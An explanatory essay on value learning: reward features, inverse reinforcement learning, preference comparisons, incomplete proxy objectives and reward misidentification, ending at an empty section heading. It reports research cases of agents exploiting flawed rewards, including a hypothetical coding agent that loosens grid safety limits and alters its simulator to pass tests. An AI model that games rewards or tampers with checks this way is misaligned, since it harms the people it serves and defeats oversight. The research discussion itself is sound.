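# Why learned objectives must capture what people care about: specifying features for value learning

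## Value learning, reward functions and features

Value learning is the task of inferring what people want from their behaviour, judgements or statements, so that a machine can act on it. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up because the obvious alternative, writing the goal down by hand, works badly for most of the things people care about. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as their case. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays clear of the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and perhaps leans towards the middle lane. Both authors could drive, and they still doubted that they could write down how these considerations trade off against each other. Showing someone how to drive is much easier. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, draws a comparison with vision: hardly anyone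 could write a rule that picks out cats in a video, yet programmers can train a system that does it, and perhaps a system could learn goals in a similar way. (Whether a machine that understands a goal will also pursue it is a separate difficulty.)

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. Suppose the owner wants the robot to keep the cup upright and away from the laptop. The robot starts with neither preference and has only raw input, meaning unprocessed data such as camera pixels, joint positions or text. Nothing in that data marks the laptop as something to avoid or a coaster as something to ignore.

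### Scoring a path

A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or course of action a number for how good it is. A feature is an aspect of the situation that this number can depend on, such as the tilt of the cup or its distance from the laptop, and a weight is how much a feature counts. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

r(s) = w1·f1(s) + ... + wn·fn(s)

Here s is the situation or course of action, each feature f turns s into a number, and each weight w multiplies that number. A weight is positive if the owner wants more of what the feature measures and negative if she wants less.

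In this example with invented figures, a robot carrying a cup chooses between two paths described by two features, uprightness (f1) and distance from the laptop (f2), each running from 0 to 1. The straight path keeps the cup level but passes close to the laptop. The detour stays well clear of the laptop, but the arm has to twist, which tips the cup a little.

| | Uprightness (f1) | Distance from laptop (f2) |
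|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Detour | 0.8 | 0.7 |

With both weights at 1, the straight path scores 1.2 and the detour 1.5, so the robot takes the detour. For an owner who minds drips on the table far more than the risk to her laptop, we could raise w1 to 4. The straight path would then score 4.2 and the detour 3.9, so the robot would take the straight path. The detour scores higher exactly when w2 is more than 0.4 times w1, so the choice depends only on the ratio of the weights.

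Suppose a better wrist lets the arm keep the cup level on both paths, so that both score 1.0 on uprightness. The detour then wins for every positive value of w2. Without the distance feature, however, both paths score w1, so they tie whatever its value. If the robot's planner breaks ties by taking the shorter route, it carries the coffee past the keyboard. More evidence about the owner can correct a wrong weight, but it cannot supply a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues point out that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, however flexible the function that combines them. For example, a neural network that receives only uprightness also gives the two paths the same score.

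### Demonstrations and comparisons

The owner does not hand over a list of weights. The robot has to estimate them, most often from demonstrations or from comparisons.

To give a demonstration, the owner might take hold of the arm and guide the cup across the table. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well under it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the demonstrator was doing well by her own standards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions that fit a given behaviour and found that there are a great many, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because under it no other behaviour would have been better. They proposed choosing a fitting reward that separates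 the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This heuristic picks a candidate but gives no evidence that the candidate is the owner's reward function.

Abbeel and Ng worked around this problem. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features the designer already knows. For any policy (a rule for choosing actions), they add up each feature over time, counting later moments less, and average the totals over many runs. The policy's value is the weighted sum of these averages. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the pool, and repeats until the margin is negligible. Some mixture of the policies in the pool then has nearly the same feature totals as the expert. Policies with the same totals have the same value, whatever the true weights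 are. The robot can therefore perform about as well as the expert even though, as Abbeel and Ng state, it may not recover the expert's reward.

In an experiment on a simulated highway, controllers learned driving styles from two-minute demonstrations. Five of the 15 features described the car's lane, including driving off the road on either side, and ten described the distance to the nearest car ahead or behind. One style avoided collisions, another hit as many cars as possible, and the learned controllers reproduced both. With the same features, the weight on collisions was about −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the destructive one.

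The guarantee depends heavily on the list of features, because the robot matches the expert only on what the list contains. If the true reward includes a remainder that the features miss, Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest value the remainder takes in any situation. This bound is reassuring when the remainder is small everywhere, but much less so when the features omit something people care about a lot, such as a laptop.

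Comparisons suit tasks that people can recognise but not perform. Hardly anyone could steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

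P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) is the total reward of clip A. The difference between two clips' rewards predicts how often people prefer one to the other, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward function until its predictions best fit the recorded choices. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

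With both weights at 1, the formula gives the detour a lead of 0.5 over the other level path and predicts that the owner will choose it 62% of the time. If she actually chooses it nine times in ten, the lead must be about 2.2, and fitting the data raises w2 to about 4.4. Without the distance feature, the prediction stays at 50% for any weight on uprightness, so her choices appear random. The predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change them.

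### Hand-written features and raw input

A robot needs more than the two features used in the illustration. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a version of the same task in which an arm must hold a cup upright and not move it above electronics. This version uses about 95 hand-written features, which cover distances to objects, the orientation of the gripper, the direction of approach to the goal, and whether an object is electronic, which someone had to think to include.

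A short list of relevant features rules out most of the functions that a learner would otherwise have to consider, and a few demonstrations can then determine the weights. In a grid-world experiment with 64 features, Abbeel and Ng found that their algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they told it in advance which features had nonzero weight. But designers cannot foresee everything that might matter to a user, and Bobu and colleagues say the full list is impossible to specify for most real tasks.

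The alternative is to fit a neural network to raw input and have it learn its own features. Christiano and colleagues did this for Atari games, giving the reward network frames from the screen and no hand-written features. *Robometer* (2026) fits a reward to robot videos with a network already trained on images and text. The network takes in two videos at once and outputs a preference, whereas the older method scores each video separately and uses the Bradley-Terry formula. On the test videos, this raised the measure of how well the reward ranked robot behaviour from 0.325 to 0.655.

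Such a network doesn't need a handwritten list of features, but it has to learn which aspects of the input matter and how to combine them at the same time, from the same data. If the owner demonstrates a path around the laptop, a reward for level cups or curved paths may fit the demonstration just as well as a reward for avoiding the laptop. Telling these rewards apart takes many varied demonstrations, which people find laborious to provide. One response, which Bobu and colleagues favour, is to have people teach the robot the features separately before it learns the reward.

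### The argument for features

The case for paying attention to features has four steps.

1. People can supply only a limited amount of data about what they want.
2. Many different objectives fit that data equally well.
3. A machine that optimises one of these objectives ends up in situations unlike the data, and there the objectives can disagree.
4. What the machine does then depends on which features its objective tracks.

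The opening step is limited partly by quantity and partly by skill. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a person teaching a robot to carry coffee struggles to control the cup's angle, its distance from the laptop and the risk of collision at the same time. As a result, the robot reliably keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop. It cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether the distance was unimportant or the person just failed to show it consistently. Spoken instructions can be incomplete too. In an example from *Masked IRL* (2025), "Stay away" might refer to the laptop, the table or the person, although the phrase and a demonstration together can often make the meaning clear when neither does alone.

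Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even infinite data of the same kind may not close the gap. If two reward functions produce exactly the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations will distinguish them. Likewise, comparisons cannot distinguish reward functions that produce the same preferences. This is usually called partial identifiability, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines as the existence of several rewards that are equally plausible given the feedback.

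Ambiguity does no harm on its own. Doubling both weights in the coffee example gives a different reward function but the same path. According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. It is therefore a problem only when objectives that agree on the data lead to different actions where the robot goes next.

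If the laptop never moves, "keep away from the laptop" and "keep away from that patch of table" fit the same evidence. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reports a test of this problem in which people corrected only the robot's movements. All the models learned to respond to the area where the laptop and the cup had started out, rather than to the laptop itself. When the teaching data included moving the laptop, one of the models learned something close to the intended feature. The test covers only one scene, but it shows that the kind of variation in the data can matter more than the amount.

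Optimisation makes the problem worse because the machine's own behaviour changes what it encounters. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward for the video game Pong on comparisons gathered only at the beginning of training, when the agent still played badly. An agent maximising this reward sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. They fixed this by collecting comparisons throughout training, so that people judged the new behaviour too. Where that is practical, the third step is much weaker, but it remains strong where the first bad outcome does serious harm or where nobody is watching.

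### A weak claim and a strong one

The argument's conclusion has a weak and a strong reading, and people who accept one may well reject the other. On the weak reading, a value-learning system must represent the right features in some form. They can be unnamed and spread across a million parameters, as long as the objective responds to them. On the strong reading, the features must be explicit, so that a person can inspect what the system tracks and check whether it includes the laptop.

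In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) list two desirable properties of a robot's representation, the set of named or unnamed features into which it turns raw input. The person's true objective should be "realizable", meaning that the robot can express it in terms of this representation, and the representation should be interpretable. Their proposed measure of alignment falls between these two properties. It finds the linear map that best reconstructs the person's features from the robot's internal quantities, then subtracts points for the remaining error and for the number of quantities. An unnamed feature can score well if a simple calculation recovers it.

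The weak claim can seem obvious, because if the owner's approval depends on the distance to the laptop, an objective that never varies with that distance will sometimes be wrong. It is less obvious when the input is raw, because the distance can already be computed from the pixels of the camera image. Bobu and colleagues accept that using raw observations directly should in theory capture everything the person's own representation does, if the sensors pick up enough, but they consider it impractical because it would take so much varied data. For the weak claim to be worth arguing about, "represent" has to mean that the learned objective changes with the distance in the right way, including in places where nobody gave a demonstration.

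The strong claim is more of a bet about engineering. An explicit list of features lets someone notice that the laptop is missing before the spill, and it lets the robot learn from less data. But somebody has to build the list and keep extending it, and Bobu and colleagues conclude that more structure improves alignment only with more human effort. A critic can accept all four steps of the argument and still expect a large network with enough varied experience to form the right features unaided. That critic has to explain how anyone would know the network had done so before the robot encountered an unfamiliar table.

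## What happens when an objective leaves out something people care about

Leaving something out of an objective does harm only if pursuing the rest of the objective makes the missing thing worse. A robot that ignores the laptop might carry hundreds of cups past it without spilling any. The amount of harm also depends on how far the machine can pursue that objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically and shows when an incomplete objective is bound to leave people worse off. The model draws on economics, which has long studied incomplete instructions.

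### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. Ideally, a contract would settle what happens in every circumstance, but the paper argues that contracts and reward functions routinely have gaps. In one example, a buyer orders 100 pounds of peas for $200, due next Tuesday. The order looks complete, but the parties don't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

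Contracts and reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. The parties to a contract cannot think of every circumstance, and they stop drafting when another clause seems more trouble than it is worth. They also leave out terms that depend on things a court could not observe or nobody can describe clearly. Designers of reward functions also overlook circumstances and limit their effort, and they want some things that no known training method can teach. Parties who expect to know more later may deliberately leave a term open and renegotiate, much as a designer may plan to revise a reward after watching the system work. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would have to set the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

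The analogy is imperfect because a builder has interests of her own and needs an incentive to put the customer's first, whereas a machine's goal comes from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this difference is smaller than it looks, because when the written reward differs from what the designer wants, a machine can earn a high reward while harming her interests. Machines also lack the law and custom that supply unwritten terms in human contracts. A court can use these to decide, for example, what an order for peas means after a hurricane. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on machines that could fill gaps by drawing on the same norms.

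### A model with limited resources

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, each scaled so that more of it raises her utility. The robot's objective, or proxy, also rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, and having more of any attribute requires more resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually, and in the long run it raises the proxy as high as the resources allow.

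By Theorem 1, if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and raise its score by spending the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so it would not have settled. This holds even though the proxy doesn't reward lowering the missing attribute itself.

The person need not be worse off when an omitted attribute falls to its minimum. In an invented example with two attributes, utility is x + y, which cannot exceed 10, and neither x nor y can fall below 0. A robot that starts at (2, 2) and maximises x alone ends at (10, 0). Utility rises from 4 to 10, the highest possible, because each unit of y given up allows one more unit of x.

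Theorem 2 gives the exact condition under which such trades turn bad. It concerns the set of all states that the resources allow, ignoring the floors, and that give the person a utility of at least u. The condition is that this set is compact for every u, however low, which here means that it does not stretch to infinity in any direction. If the condition holds, then for any u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, full optimisation brings utility down to u or lower whenever that attribute's floor is low enough. If the condition fails, a robot can fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to some fixed level or better. The x + y case fails the condition because (10, 0), (1000, −990) and so on without end all have a utility of 10.

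The proof uses the same trade. When the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, the robot can lower the missing attribute further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state scores higher than anything in the set, so it lies outside the set and its utility is below u.

A world typically meets the condition through diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses. They show that the condition holds if each attribute contributes to utility and to resource use separately from the others, if its sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases but shrinks towards zero, and if the resources needed for a further unit never drop below some positive minimum.

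### A worked example: ranking posts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a platform that ranks content for its users. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only A and B in the proxy.

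The table combines these formulas with an invented starting point, an invented path, and the assumption that no attribute can fall below 0. As in the paper's example, the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare capacity used up | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
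| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start the squares add up to 80, so the system can raise A and B for a while without lowering C and D. After that, every gain in A and B lowers C and D. This trade increases utility until the values reach (5, 5, 5, 5) and reduces it from then on. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers utility by 1.86. A designer who watched only the proxy would see improvement throughout.

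Changes in sensitivity explain the turn. With these formulas, an attribute at level x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x). At the start, this is 0.25 for A and B and about 0.08 for C and D, so favouring A and B (revenue and engagement) makes sense. At (7, 7, 1, 1), it is about 0.07 for A and B and 0.5 for C and D, but the proxy still puts no weight on C and D. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and optimisation eventually reduced utility in each case.

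### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem concerns the end of the process. If the platform in the table stopped at any point before reaching (7, 7, 1, 1), people would be better off than at the start.

The outcome also depends on how far the neglected attributes can fall and where they start. With floors at 0, utility in the example ends at 14.14, a modest loss from 16. If the platform had started at (1, 1, 1, 1), with a utility of 4, the same end state would be a large gain. The example shows how utility can rise and then fall, but the paper's formulas cannot produce the unlimited loss that the theorem describes. The theorem assumes that having less of something always frees resources. Because the formulas use squares, a diversity of −3 uses as much capacity as +3, so pushing diversity below zero frees nothing.

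The assumption that attributes compete is easier to doubt. With the better wrist described earlier, the robot can keep the cup level and stay a safe distance from the laptop. An objective that leaves out the distance then scores paths near and far from the laptop equally, so it doesn't push the robot towards the laptop. Attributes can also support one another. If users abandon an unpleasant platform, ad revenue can't stay high after well-being collapses, so a system that maximises revenue has to maintain well-being to some extent. The model excludes such links because it lets any attribute fall while the others stay the same.

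The theorem is also limited to proxies that ignore some attributes completely, according to an objection by Neth reported in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026). An objective might instead respond to every attribute, but in a simpler way than the person does. Cross and colleagues find a condition under which catastrophic objectives of this kind also exist.

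Their simplest result, which does not involve attributes, supposes a test that guarantees a machine's scores match people's on all but a certain fraction of a finite number of states. If people's scores vary between states and none is perfect, some catastrophic scoring will pass any such test that allows even one mismatch. In their illustration, a machine controls two railway switches, giving four possible outcomes. People score three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and score the fourth, a crash, 0. A scoring that copies the first three numbers but gives the crash 1.0 is wrong on only one outcome in four, yet a machine that optimises it will crash the trains. This proves that such a scoring could pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is stronger in this respect because, under its conditions, every proxy that leaves something out eventually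 does harm.

### Limiting side effects and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing anything the objective omits. Suppose the proxy is the person's own utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their present values. As long as the robot leaves those attributes alone, the proxy equals the utility, so raising the proxy also raises the utility. In the example, the platform would hold C and D at 6 and stop at a utility of 19.48. This is difficult because a designer who could not list everything that matters must now make sure the robot changes nothing that was left out. Early methods penalise changes to the world as a whole, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a robust version to remain hard to build.

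The other remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. With no further assumptions, she can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately, because before her next check the robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in one the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient and never lowers an omitted attribute further than its proxy requires. If the proxy then contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, any sufficiently small step that raises the proxy also raises utility. The person can guide the robot through a series of such steps, as long as it moves slowly compared with how often she checks.

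At the start of the example she would choose A and B, the most sensitive attributes. The guarantee holds until (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal and she should stop. Here that is also the best possible state, but the method does not guarantee reaching the best state in general. Combining the two remedies does guarantee that utility converges to its maximum, provided that utility and resource use have the usual curved shapes. In each round of the combined method, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed.

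These guarantees ask a lot of the person. At every check she has to see how diversity and well-being are doing and know how much she now cares about each, although the designers left them out because they were hard to measure. Repeated updating is most promising for things that people recognise when they see them and could not have listed beforehand. It helps much less with a slow decline that nobody notices. The machine must also let her make the change. (A method called inverse reward design starts elsewhere, by treating the written objective as evidence of what the designer meant.)

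### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

An objective can also include features it should leave out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream. The feature "contains vegetables" predicts her choices well in both cases, so a good fit to the data doesn't show that it belongs in the objective.

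Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that rewarding a machine for the steps that lead to a goal can be disastrous, even though a person would take those steps too. In the common state nothing happens, and at each time step the machine has only a small chance of moving on to the instrumental goal, a means that carries a penalty of 1 for every time step spent there. From there the machine can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which is what the person actually wants. Reaching the terminal goal gives a large reward and sends the machine back to the common state.

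Suppose the common state lasts 100 steps on average and the terminal goal gives a reward of 100. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is +1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a full round scores 101 in 102 steps, slightly less than 1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal scores exactly 1 per step. This error of 2 points is small next to the terminal goal's 100, but it makes a machine that maximises the learned reward stay at the instrumental goal forever. The person then loses 1 at every step, the worst average possible.

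The general result uses a mixture. Let r be the true reward of a state and V its value, which here means the future reward a person can expect from it under the best policy, measured relative to the average. Apart from changes of scale, the learned reward is

(1 − β)·r + β·V

where β is the degree to which it confuses the two. However small β is, the machine gets stuck if the terminal goal is valuable enough and the common state lasts long enough. For a β of 0.1, the proof covers every case in which the goal pays more than 900 and the common state lasts more than 30 steps on average.

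Ordinary training on comparisons can cause this confusion. Researchers usually apply the Bradley-Terry formula on the assumption that people judge a clip by what happens in it, but people may prefer a clip because of where it leads. Marklund and colleagues consider people who judge single steps this way. If the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant even with unlimited data, so the confusion is total. With longer clips, the learned reward is a blend of r and V, which can still leave the machine stuck.

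A task is vulnerable when the states with high reward are hard to revisit and some state with good prospects but poor reward is easy to revisit. The video game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. A player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key that completes the level, which ends the game. In an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the conference version of the paper, point out that a video of the agent shows a high learned reward as it climbs. They also imagine an artificial therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A machine that learned to value the one-minute exercises could repeat them endlessly, particularly because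 a cured patient would stop coming.

The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. Rewarding progress is not always a mistake. They cite a 1999 method for adding such rewards without changing which policies are best. The theorem means that finding every feature that influences people's choices is not enough, because the learner also has to work out which ones people value for their own sake.

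### How much an objective has to specify

Most known cases of machines exploiting a flawed reward have been harmless, and designers could usually fix them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy add in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that it is unclear whether the disasters in earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, would be easy to avoid. In their model, which leaves out attributes and resource limits, a fixed objective scores each outcome, and a very capable machine that knows its environment finds the best policy for that objective. They ask how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain for the result to be safe.

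Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it scores below a threshold set between two baselines, which represent different kinds of ignorance. The first is like a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which will probably fall over and be useless but safe. The second is like a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective, which might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The danger in their model therefore comes from competence. In one example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. It could loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator, leaving the grid vulnerable to a catastrophic blackout. A designer could rule out this trick after seeing it, but the researchers argue that there are too many others to list in advance.

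Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information a safe objective needs:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [v·log₂(v/q) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here v is the safety threshold and q is the average score from competently pursuing an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has some chance that a capable machine could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the machine might face, and p is the highest such chance for any outcome. The part in square brackets grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Since that outcome may be impossible, the designer needs a contingency plan of roughly 1/p safe outcomes.

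The minimum depends heavily on v, q and p. With v at 0.5, q at 0.01 and p at one in a million, it is only about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The minimum is that large only if q is almost exactly zero, meaning that a competent agent pursuing an arbitrary objective almost never produces an acceptable outcome.

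Like the ranking example, their model favours stopping optimisation in time. They prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some objective will do better than the safe but useless baseline if the machine pursues it with limited force. This holds as long as the equally good uninformed policies sometimes differ in their actual results. In practice, developers limit this force by keeping a trained system close to its starting point or ending training early. The theorem about information assumes that the objective never changes, and they do not settle when continual updating would avert catastrophe.

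The assumption most relevant to features is that the score of one outcome gives no information about the score of any other. Features break this assumption, because someone who learns that a wet laptop is bad has learned something about every outcome in which the laptop gets wet. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same score and scores in different groups are unrelated. The result then depends on the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. They argue that grouping barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is plausible for small groups of nearly identical outcomes but less so for broad features, because the laptop stays dry in countless different futures and a competent robot can almost always reach one of them.

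## Why an objective fitted to raw input can learn the wrong thing

One way to avoid leaving out the laptop is to give everything the sensors measure to the robot's reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons. The network can then compute the distance between the cup and the laptop, but it can also compute thousands of other quantities, and many of them correlate with the owner's approval in the data she happened to supply.

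### A spoon that goes past the mouth

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. The robot's inputs include the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In a simplified version, the position is a signed number, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The patient wants the spoon at the mouth, so a suitable reward is the negative of the spoon's distance from the mouth. A network could instead learn the negative of the signed position. The table compares these two rewards at four invented training positions and at one position missing from the training data.

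| Position of the spoon | Minus the distance | Minus the signed position |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 |
| 20 cm in front | −20 | −20 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm past the mouth, behind the head | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards are equal at the four training positions, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same predictions for both. Even ten thousand comparisons among these positions could not distinguish them, nor could a test on similar positions. But the second reward is +20 when the spoon is behind the head and only 0 when it is at the mouth. A robot that maximises this reward brings the spoon to the mouth and keeps going, because each further centimetre adds a point.

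The input here contains all the necessary information. The sign distinguishes the back of the head from the front, and even a small network can turn a signed number into a distance. But if a designer had supplied only the distance as a feature, no reward based on it could have scored a spoon 20 cm behind the mouth differently from one 20 cm in front.

A single comparison could also distinguish the rewards. Minus the distance is higher for a spoon 10 cm in front than for one 20 cm behind, while minus the signed position is higher for the one behind. However, sensible attempts at feeding don't pass behind the head, so recordings of them rarely contain such a pair. If one comparison in 50 were of this kind, a network that had learned the signed position would still get at least 98% of a similar test right.

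### Accurate rewards and bad behaviour

Tien and colleagues tested for this kind of error in what they present as the first systematic study of it in preference learning. They used three simulated tasks: touching a target with the tip of a two-jointed arm, feeding a patient, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a true reward function, so they could compute the comparisons instead of asking people. They trained an expert on the true reward and recorded it while replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, so the recordings ranged from skilled to entirely random behavior.

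Tien and colleagues fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons for each task, made by pairing up 324 recordings. They tested the model on 1,770 comparisons among 60 other recordings, then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward. The model's input contained all the information needed to work out the true reward. The figures below are averages over three training runs with different random starting points.

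| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success rate of a robot trained on the learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate of a robot trained on the true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Learned reward earned by the first robot | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the second robot | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

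The learned rewards identified the better of two recordings more than 90% of the time, yet a robot trained on them almost never scratched the itch. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, which occurs when a learned reward does well on held-out comparisons but produces poor behaviour when a robot optimises it.

Reinforcement learning is unreliable, so the low success rates could have come from the robot failing to maximise the learned reward, rather than from a flaw in the reward itself. To check, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both robots, as the last two rows show. If the optimisation had failed, the competent robot should have scored higher. The incompetent robot scored higher in all three tasks, so the optimiser had found behaviour that the learned reward scored highly.

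The same check gave a different result on HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated running robot. With the largest dataset, the learned reward gave the competent runner about 816 and the robot trained on the learned reward only 191. The reward model had ranked the two correctly, so the failure was in the reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues attribute the correct ranking to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, and the network received that speed directly as an input. Misidentification is therefore not inevitable, at least when one ready-made feature accounts for nearly all of the reward.

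In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, even though its reward model had correctly scored a recording of a folded arm below one of a successful reach. In the recordings, speed was weakly correlated with reward, and the network had given it a small positive weight. This did little harm at speeds within the recorded range, but the robot spun so fast that the reward it gained from speed exceeded the reward it lost by missing the target.

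In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. A correct reward would start to fall once the spoon passed the mouth, but the learned reward kept rising at a nearly constant rate. In the scratching task, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

Human error cannot explain these results, because the comparisons contained no mistakes. However, the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and the experiments used only three seeds.

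### What made the learned rewards worse

Tien and colleagues then removed what they call distractor features, inputs that have no influence on the true reward. In the reaching task, these included the angles and speeds of the joints. Performance improved greatly without them, and it fell almost in proportion to the number left in. In the feeding task, removing distractors did not help, because the error involved the spoon's position, which does affect the true reward but which the learner used in the wrong form.

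When the simulated raters made mistakes in their comparisons, the robots' behaviour got much worse even though the reward models' accuracy stayed high. The raters sometimes chose at random with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry formula, gave less weight to the early part of a recording, skipped pairs in which both recordings were bad, or gave the wrong answer one time in ten. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on fewer comparisons, so a developer who chose between them by accuracy alone could pick the worse one.

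Raw input can leave out a feature, as a designer's list can, because sensors don't record everything. In separate runs of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the reward model. Robots trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model had that information and 4.0% of the time when it didn't. Without it, the robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the failure came from the reward model, which could not learn what the task was without that information.

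Larger networks helped consistently only in the feeding task with the largest dataset. In the reaching task with the same amount of data, performance rose with network size at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. The extra capacity seems to have gone into fitting the recorded behaviour. On a scale where 0 means that two reward functions are equivalent, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recorded behaviour (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour that optimisation produced (0.707 against 0.598).

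The scratching task gives the study's best evidence for explicit features. To scratch, the robot has to touch the itch, move the point of contact by more than a minimum distance and keep the force below a limit. The input contained the positions and forces needed to check these conditions, but more data, larger networks and the removal of distractors did not get the robot to scratch. Adding one hand-written input, which recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully, improved performance dramatically. However, that input already contains much of the answer, and somebody has to know enough about the task to write it.

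### A correct reward and the wrong goal

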